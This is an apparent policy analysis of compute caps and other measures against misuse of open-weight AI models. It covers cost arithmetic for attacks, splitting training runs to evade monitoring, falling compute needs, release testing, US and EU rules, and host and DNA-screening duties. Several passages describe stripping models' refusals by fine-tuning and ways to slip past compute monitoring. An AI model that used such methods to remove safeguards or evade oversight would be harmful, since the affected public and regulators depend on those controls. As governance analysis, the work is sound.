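### Attacks that need many copies

Supporters of caps sometimes argue that caps would hold back attacks that need thousands of copies of a model at once, and the arithmetic partly supports this. If generating text is a tenth as efficient as training, GLM-5.2 needs about 55 hours on one H100 to complete a full-length run on AISI's simulated network. Two thousand such runs a day would need around 4,600 H100s. An attacker with sixteen H100s could manage about seven runs a day.

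But the attacker could rent the chips. At the $46 per run that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, two thousand runs would cost $92,000. A criminal group might be unable to pay that every day, but a state could. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow those runs, because monitors at large facilities would at first only distinguish inference from training. A monitored data centre could still rent out its chips to run old models, even to customers in countries that had not signed.

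Scher and colleagues recognize this. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous, and they say controls on inference would be more invasive. The draft would also let the coalition's governing council limit how many AI chips factories produce each year, which would eventually hold down the total number of copies worldwide. But that limit would hardly affect an attacker who needs only a few thousand chips out of millions.

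The cap restricts large attacks only if the companies that rent out chips also check their customers. By itself, it mainly pushes large-scale users from private clusters to commercial ones. That could still help an investigation, because a commercial provider has payment records and can close an account.

### Dividing a training run among small sites

A group might split a large training run among many clusters, each just small enough to escape monitoring. A hundred sites with sixteen H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if exchanging results between sites took no time.

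Exchanging updates between sites does take time, and the draft relies on this delay. It counts chips in different places as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, sharing one full update of GLM-5.2's 753 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take about eight minutes. In ordinary training, chips exchange results many times a minute, so the sites would spend nearly all their time waiting.

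Known methods can reduce the waiting, such as letting each site train alone for hours before it shares anything. Low-rank adaptation also shrinks the update to a small fraction of its size, which makes further training easier to divide than training from scratch. For this reason the draft forbids research on decentralised training and treats any chips that work together on one task as a single cluster, however slow the links. Splitting a run would therefore break the rules, but to catch it, inspectors would have to discover that a hundred small, apparently unrelated sites were cooperating.

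It would also be expensive, since a hundred clusters at $500,000 each come to $50 million. The organiser would have to buy 1,600 chips without attracting attention while states tracked chip sales. A government could do that, and perhaps a very rich company could too. Most of the misuse people fear from open weights needs far less computing power, so a lone attacker has no reason to try it.

### How better methods wear a cap down

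Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better ways to train models. MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster. If progress continues at the slower rate,

computing needed after t years = computing needed now ÷ 3ᵗ.

Sixteen H100s would now need 34 years to repeat GLM-5's final training run. If the compute needed to train an equally good model fell threefold each year, the same chips could train one in a year-long run starting a little over three years from now. A run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match GLM-5 about 21 months from now. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year instead, the sixteen chips could start that year-long run in about eighteen months.

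States could respond by lowering the cap, but to keep it as strict in effect as sixteen H100s are today, they would have to lower it to five after one year and to about one after two and a half. Scher and colleagues recognise that home computers would eventually become dangerous at this rate, and say that monitoring them might not work and would be wrong anyway. One commenter on MIRI's post thought that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, and concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

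Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could come with little warning while a cap is in force.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs on the spread of AI. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, and the performance effect is that each developer gets a better model from the same amount of computing. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and the delay before everyone else follows gives governments and companies some time to prepare.

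A cap changes this pattern for better and worse. The access effect continues, since falling costs still bring more people up to any given level. But the biggest spenders can no longer stay ahead by using more computing, so others catch up with them at the limit. The best models will be less capable than they would be without a cap, but when better methods make a new ability possible at that scale, many developers may reach it at about the same time. Defenders would then get less warning from a leading company that saw the danger first.

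Pilz, Heim and Brown also discuss two ways that ability spreads without anyone retraining a model: the public release of weights and industrial espionage. Neither depends on a gradual fall in costs. When Zhipu released GLM-5.3, access to a model of that ability widened in one day from a handful of companies to anyone with the hardware to run it. A cap that slows the access effect does nothing to prevent such a jump.

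*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a model can do better without any more training if it reasons at greater length, looks things up, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat extra inference as one of the gaps that a developer could exploit. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that limiting training may fail as an approach as a result, because a threshold that included inference would depend on how each user runs the model. However, it notes that a model as weak as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much inference.

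This matters more for released weights than for new models, because nobody can recall an old model when someone finds a better way to use it. The Japanese institute that tested GLM-5.3 raised the model's score more than tenfold without changing the weights. Scher and colleagues expect such discoveries and want the coalition's technical staff to watch for them. If the staff found one, they could tighten the limits on training, but people would still have the old weights and the new technique.

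To address this, MIRI's draft would also ban research that greatly reduces the computing needed to train general-purpose AI, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. If states could enforce this ban, the calculation in powers of three would no longer hold, and a cap could stay effective for decades rather than a few years. The rest of the plan therefore depends on the research ban, which is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

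Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give thresholds a less demanding role, as a first filter that regulators can use to identify models that deserve a closer look. They recommend combining thresholds with tests of ability, and think regulators might eventually count effective compute, which adjusts for better methods. The researcher Sara Hooker is more sceptical. She calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computing and danger is uncertain and changes fast (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

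Hooker's objection is strongest against a threshold meant to identify dangerous models. MIRI instead concludes from the same uncertainty that the limit should be low enough to leave a margin for error. That argument is reasonable for models that nobody has trained yet, if one shares MIRI's view of the danger. It doesn't help with released weights, because a person can do serious harm with them after almost no further training, so even a low limit leaves no margin.

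### What a cap does to the next model

A cap protects people mainly from models that nobody has trained yet. If a cap keeps the next base model from being more capable, it also limits what people can later make from that model by cheap fine-tuning.

The capability lag makes this protection more valuable, because without a cap each new ability of the closed models soon reaches the public. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January and the lag was three months, open-weight developers would match it by April. A strict cap that took effect in February would stop those who still needed a large training run, and the ability might then stay with one company for years, as long as nobody stole or published the model's weights.

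*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits in one country would have some of the same effect abroad. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. This depends on Chinese developers relying heavily on American ones. They probably do to some degree, but Zhipu's gains from post-training suggest they can also make a good deal of progress themselves.

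By a rough calculation, an advance that would otherwise take one year might take about two years and four months under a fixed limit on computing, if research were not restricted. Scher and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computing used to train leading models grows fourfold to fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from better methods, effective training compute grows about thirteenfold a year. Under the limit, only the threefold gain would remain. A limit well below the level of today's leading models would add a further delay at the start, since developers would first have to get back to that level.

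Whether that time is useful depends on the kind of harm. In hacking, defenders can use it to find and fix software flaws, with the help of the same models that attackers have. Scher and colleagues think it may eventually be possible to secure all critical systems, though attackers would probably be ahead for a while. They are less hopeful about biological weapons, against which there may be no adequate defence. Governments could still use the time to prepare for an outbreak, but they could not fix weaknesses in the human body the way defenders fix software. In both fields, attackers can keep using existing open-weight models during these preparations.

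### Whether the cap comes before or after release

*The Closing Window (2026)*, a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, concludes that avoiding training dangerous models would take far fewer resources than containing them afterwards. Scher and colleagues explain that if a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control every place that can run it, whereas before it exists they only have to control the places that could train it. For a model the size of GLM-5.2, governments would have to watch for single servers to stop it from being run, but only for thousands of chips working together to stop it from being trained.

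GLM-5.3 shows how much a few months can matter. Suppose the strictest draft had taken effect on 1 July 2026, when GLM-5.2 was already public. Its post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is about 1.5 percent of the computing used in GLM-5's final run. Zhipu hasn't said how much computing it used to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. If it used more than the limit after that date, it would have broken the rules. If it used between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, the American or the Chinese inspectors could have refused permission, or the coalition could have stopped the run when the model became good at building exploits. Either way, the public might have had only models that scored about 24 to 32 percent on ExploitBench, instead of one that scored 54 percent.

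If the same agreement had taken effect on 1 October, it would not have affected GLM-5.3. The weights had been public for a month, and anyone could have removed the model's refusals and run it on unmonitored chips. The agreement could still have held back a successor such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out later that month, but only if Moonshot still had much of the training left to do.

A model that a company has trained but not released falls between those cases. Scher and colleagues' draft does not forbid the company from publishing it, so a cap imposed at that stage would protect the public only if the company kept the weights secret and secure.

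A real agreement would also take time to put into effect. MIRI imagined its draft might come into force one to two years after it was written. States would then have 120 days, which is longer than the present capability lag, to find their large clusters and move them into declared facilities. Training above the limits would be illegal from the first day, but until inspectors were in place, an open-weight developer willing to cheat could have time to match the closed models that existed when the agreement began.

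Each year of delay also adds powerful models that a cap would come too late to prevent. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit for new models. Only some of those will have public weights, but someone who wants to fine-tune a model for harm needs only one capable model.

Whether a cap would come in time depends on the danger. It is probably too late to stop open-weight models from building exploits for known software flaws, because GLM-5.3 does this for a few dozen dollars on hardware that no proposal would monitor. The best open-weight models still mostly fail to complete attacks on well-defended networks, so a strict cap could prevent or delay the release of models that succeed more often. In biology, nobody has published a study of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 comparable to OpenAI's study of gpt-oss,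 so governments considering a cap for biological security don't know whether it would come before or after the release they want to prevent.

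## Measures proposed alongside a cap

A facility cap does little about weights that people already have. Governments, companies and researchers have therefore proposed measures that apply at other points, such as when a developer publishes a model, when someone modifies it or rents chips to run it, and when an attacker looks for a target. Most of these measures exist only as drafts, though some companies follow a few of them voluntarily.

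### Testing a model before release

Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they publish it, so many proposals require testing before release. In a worst-case test, the developer attacks its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and evaluates both the altered version and the one it plans to release. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary because testing only the unaltered model can miss what it will do after users modify it. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers of leading models to try removing their models' safeguards and publish the results.

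In the simplest version, a developer would remove one model's refusals and test its ability to build exploits. This could cost less than $4,000 in computing, judging by the costs of the July 2026 study of refusals and the Japanese institute's run of ExploitBench. Trying to add dangerous ability costs far more. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which a small group that publishes a speech model for a minority language could never match.

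One way to spare small developers is to make the conditions depend on what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers. Anyone could anonymously download models intended for learning. Users of stronger models for research and business might have to register, and some of those models would be available only through gated downloads or hosted access. Nobody could publish the weights of the most capable models, which only vetted organisations could use. An independent body would assign models to tiers.

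Toh and Jain would also ask whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. If they don't, the model would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. No published safeguard reliably survives such training, so this condition would probably keep most middle-tier models off public download sites.

Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer offers limited access first, watches for unexpected uses, and adjusts its safeguards or plans before publishing the weights. Honest users have to wait longer as a result. The method is good at revealing accidents and careless misuse, but a patient attacker can behave well until the weights are published.

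All these tests can miss dangers. A regulator relying on the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3 would have cleared the model. Toh and Jain add that a test result applies only to the version tested, and that nobody has to test the versions users make by fine-tuning the model, merging it with others or connecting it to tools. A worst-case test covers only the later versions that the developer thinks of and can build with the methods available at the time.

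### American policy on release

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reported on models with widely available weights. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act as they improved. That advice predates DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

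Two years later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

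The administration finalised the details of its testing framework in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Three people familiar with the policy said that it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). One justification for the exemption was that open models were well behind the best American ones, but this became weaker a few weeks later, when Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3. The exemption also covers the only models that a government cannot have withdrawn if it discovers a danger after release.

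Open-source developers also had little chance to comment. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left them out when it previewed the framework for large companies. If a later version covered open weights, the companies that had already read the rules would have a head start in complying.

People also disagree about how voluntary the policy is. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework and the administration's other actions since April amount to licensing in practice. In October the White House and several leading companies added a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation. This kind of pressure works best on a few American companies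 that want good relations with Washington, and much less on the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot.

Three bills in Congress would go further, each setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
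| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

A power to block release matters most for open-weight models. But American regulators couldn't stop a company in Beijing from publishing one. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to come into effect, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. A developer that released a model every two months, the interval between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, could publish nine in those 18 months.

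Congress is also considering a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### The case against restricting release

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter dated 24 July 2026, compares open weights to the open-source software movement of the 1980s. Programmers in that movement challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Their successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet and many US military systems.

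Comparing open-weight models to open-source software is a good argument about their benefits but a poor one about their danger. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix that users have good reason to install, but a person who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install an update that restores its refusals.

Both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia profits from every additional model, because people need chips to run it. Anthropic, the industry's clearest sceptic of open weights at the frontier, sells access to closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right that nobody can revoke published weights, even if his company gains from the argument. But that doesn't settle which models are dangerous enough to withhold.

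The objection about power is that restrictions would leave a few companies and governments to decide who may use advanced AI. Gomes argues that renting access doesn't solve this, even though poor countries can now afford it. He cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, but says a country that rents a model can't adapt it fully to its own language and institutions, and has to send its data through a foreign provider. A facility cap makes the objection stronger, because fewer places could train an alternative.

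Restricting access to model weights would also hinder safety research. Nearly all the experiments on removing refusals, building lasting safeguards and filtering training data required that access. Toh and Jain would give auditors and other testers special access to restricted models, which would allow some of this work to continue. But somebody would have to choose the testers, and a developer or government could turn away those it expected to be critical.

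Gomes also expects restrictions to push activity to places where authorities see less of it. He cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of 302 organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey shows how poorly a ban works when anyone with a browser can use the alternative, but it provides little evidence about unpublished models. Gomes accepts that people would stay in monitored systems more often if governments paired restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, though some would still evade the restrictions.

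A stronger objection is that a ban on open-weight releases in one country would push users to models from another. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection for developers who meet set conditions. If the United States alone banned releases, attackers would lose future versions of Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open but could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better than Ergo. The ban would add almost no security, and many businesses would switch to Chinese models. It would achieve much more if China joined, but Beijing's draft export rules would license open-source releases almost automatically.

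### Rules for people who modify models

Some rules apply to whoever changes a model after its release. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has legal duties, such as documenting how it works. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The indicative test is

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model.

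The new provider's duties generally cover only the modification. The threshold for GLM-5.2 is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 9.5 trillion tokens, using the final training run of its predecessor GLM-5 as the original. The table compares several projects with the threshold for the model each one started from.

| Modification | Amount used | One third of original training | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
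| Ten-million-token fine-tune of GLM-5.2 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.0001% |
| Alpaca | 24 chip-hours | 27,477 chip-hours | 0.09% |
| Attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models | 305 million tokens | 183 billion tokens | 0.2% |
| A month of training GLM-5.2 on sixteen H100s | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7% |
| $1 million of training on gpt-oss-120b | 200,000 chip-hours | 700,000 chip-hours | 29% |

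Someone would have to repeat the ten-million-token fine-tune about 950,000 times to reach the threshold. Sixteen H100s would need more than eleven years to reach it. Even the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study could spend $3.5 million on gpt-oss-120b without becoming a provider.

The test exempts the many businesses that make small changes to a model, as was probably intended. Gomes calls the result a regulatory blind spot. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because a threshold low enough to cover the removal of a model's refusals would also cover almost every legitimate project.

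American drafts differ on this point. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. That closes the EU's gap on paper, but it makes a developer of a hospital that adapts a model to its records as well as a person who removes a model's safeguards to commit fraud. The burden on the hospital would depend on the duties that developers have. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied mainly to large developers and left the regulator to define a "substantial" modification, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

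A rule could instead depend on the effect of a change, for example whether the new version still refuses dangerous requests. Businesses would have to test for this, since fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals by accident. It would also be hard to say who was responsible. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified by many people in several countries, each of whom may make only a small change.

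Gomes also proposes liability for harm. He explains that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, companies that deploy modified models can be liable for defective products. That gives a business a reason to test before selling. He concedes that liability does little about non-commercial misuse, and no rule for people who modify models can be enforced against a criminal who works on a private machine and publishes nothing.

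### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

The size of the best open-weight models gives regulators another point of control. Few people can run Kimi K3 quickly at home. Renting the 18 H100s it needs costs $90 an hour, at $5 an hour for each GPU. Many criminals could afford that, but a rental leaves a customer account and a payment record.

Rules for companies that host models, run them or rent out computing power have to differ because these companies have access to different information. A repository such as Hugging Face can inspect the files people upload and track how often others download them, so it could check altered models before listing them. A company that runs models for customers handles their prompts and the answers, so it can filter both and look for misuse. A company that rents out bare machines may know only who is paying and how many chips they use, but it could verify the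 identity of large customers.

Tech Against Terrorism wants such companies to make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. Just Security proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write testing standards for cloud providers, coding platforms and other software companies. The standards would be voluntary at first. Large customers would then demand them, and the government would include them in its contracts, as it did with the institute's guidance on protecting sensitive information at defence contractors. The testing, including regular tests of Chinese models, would cost about $60 million a year.

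Many hosts currently promise little about the safety of the models they offer. Microsoft states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the safety assessment to the customer. Common standards would improve on that, but they mostly protect the customer, for example from a model with hidden backdoors or one that an attacker can hijack. A model that meets the standards can still help a malicious customer who removes its refusals afterwards, and only checks on customers and their use address that danger.

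Legitimate users lose some privacy under those checks. A law firm that rents machines to keep its clients' documents away from an AI company won't want the cloud company to read them instead. Checking only identity and payment is less intrusive but doesn't show what a customer runs. Small hosts would also have more trouble paying for the checks than Amazon or Microsoft, which could concentrate the market.

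Developers can also use their licences to set conditions for hosts, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3. A licence could require hosts to check their customers, though a host that serves criminals would presumably ignore that requirement.

Some people would avoid all these companies by using smaller models on their own machines, keeping most of a large model in ordinary server memory and accepting slower output, or renting from a host in a country with no such rules. These duties are therefore most useful against large operations that need the best models at full speed.

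### Registering small clusters

States could also require the owners of small clusters to register them. A register of owners and locations would help the police find machines after an attack and make it harder to gather many chips secretly, but it would not reveal what the machines are doing.

Gomes wants the hardware to provide that information. He proposes chips that would produce verifiable records of training runs, a process called attestation, and could limit the computing available for work without such a record. Developers could then publish weights widely while governments monitored the machines that train and run them. He acknowledges that chips already in use lack the feature, that nobody has run such a system on a large scale, and that it raises civil liberties questions.

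Enforcement would be hard because even an accurate automatic check could produce mostly false alarms. The million or so AI chips that may have unknown owners would fill 125,000 servers with eight chips each. Suppose states found and registered all of these servers, one in 10,000 was in criminal use, and the check caught every such case but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. Inspectors would get about 1,260 alarms, of which only 12 or 13 would be real, so most of the machines they searched would belong to innocent owners.

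Those owners would include hospitals, newspapers and university laboratories, some of which bought their own machines to keep data confidential. In an authoritarian country, the government would also learn from the register which of its critics can run AI without supervision. The register would still miss people who use gaming cards and server memory, unless it also covered ordinary computers.

### Early access for defenders

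Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, which gives defenders time to prepare if they can use the closed models first. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, selected organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws.

The June executive order extends the idea by letting the government and a developer choose trusted partners together. It also directs officials to help agencies and small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get AI security tools. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. Joining is voluntary for AI companies and operators.

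Finding a flaw early helps only those who install the repair in time. Suppose half the remaining vulnerable machines receive a repair each month after its publication. Then

share still exposed = 0.5^(lag − time needed to write the repair),

with both times in months. If defenders find a flaw as soon as they get the closed model and take two months to write the repair, a seven-month lag leaves about 3 percent of machines exposed when attackers get a comparable open model. A three-month lag leaves half of them exposed. Ten thousand flaws would also strain the people who write repairs, many of them volunteers. Faster repair is therefore worth as much as a longer lag, and governments can pay for it without restricting anyone's model.

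Early access has its own risks. Each additional partner is another possible source of leaks, and contractors have already used Mythos Preview without permission. Organisations without early access have to wait while their competitors fix their systems. The method also depends on closed models reaching each dangerous ability first. If an open-weight model reached one first, defenders would get only as much warning as its developer chose to give, which was two weeks for GLM-5.3.

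### Checks on physical materials

Early access helps defenders less against biological weapons, which they can't counter by patching software. But an attacker with good instructions still needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy the DNA. These checks work the same way whether the customer's instructions came from an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook.

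In 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy made-to-order DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Screening costs suppliers money and can delay legitimate work, since vaccine researchers often need sequences from the organisms it flags. It fails if some suppliers don't take part, or if a dangerous sequence doesn't resemble any in the database. It also can't stop attacks that require no made-to-order DNA, so governments can't rely on it alone.
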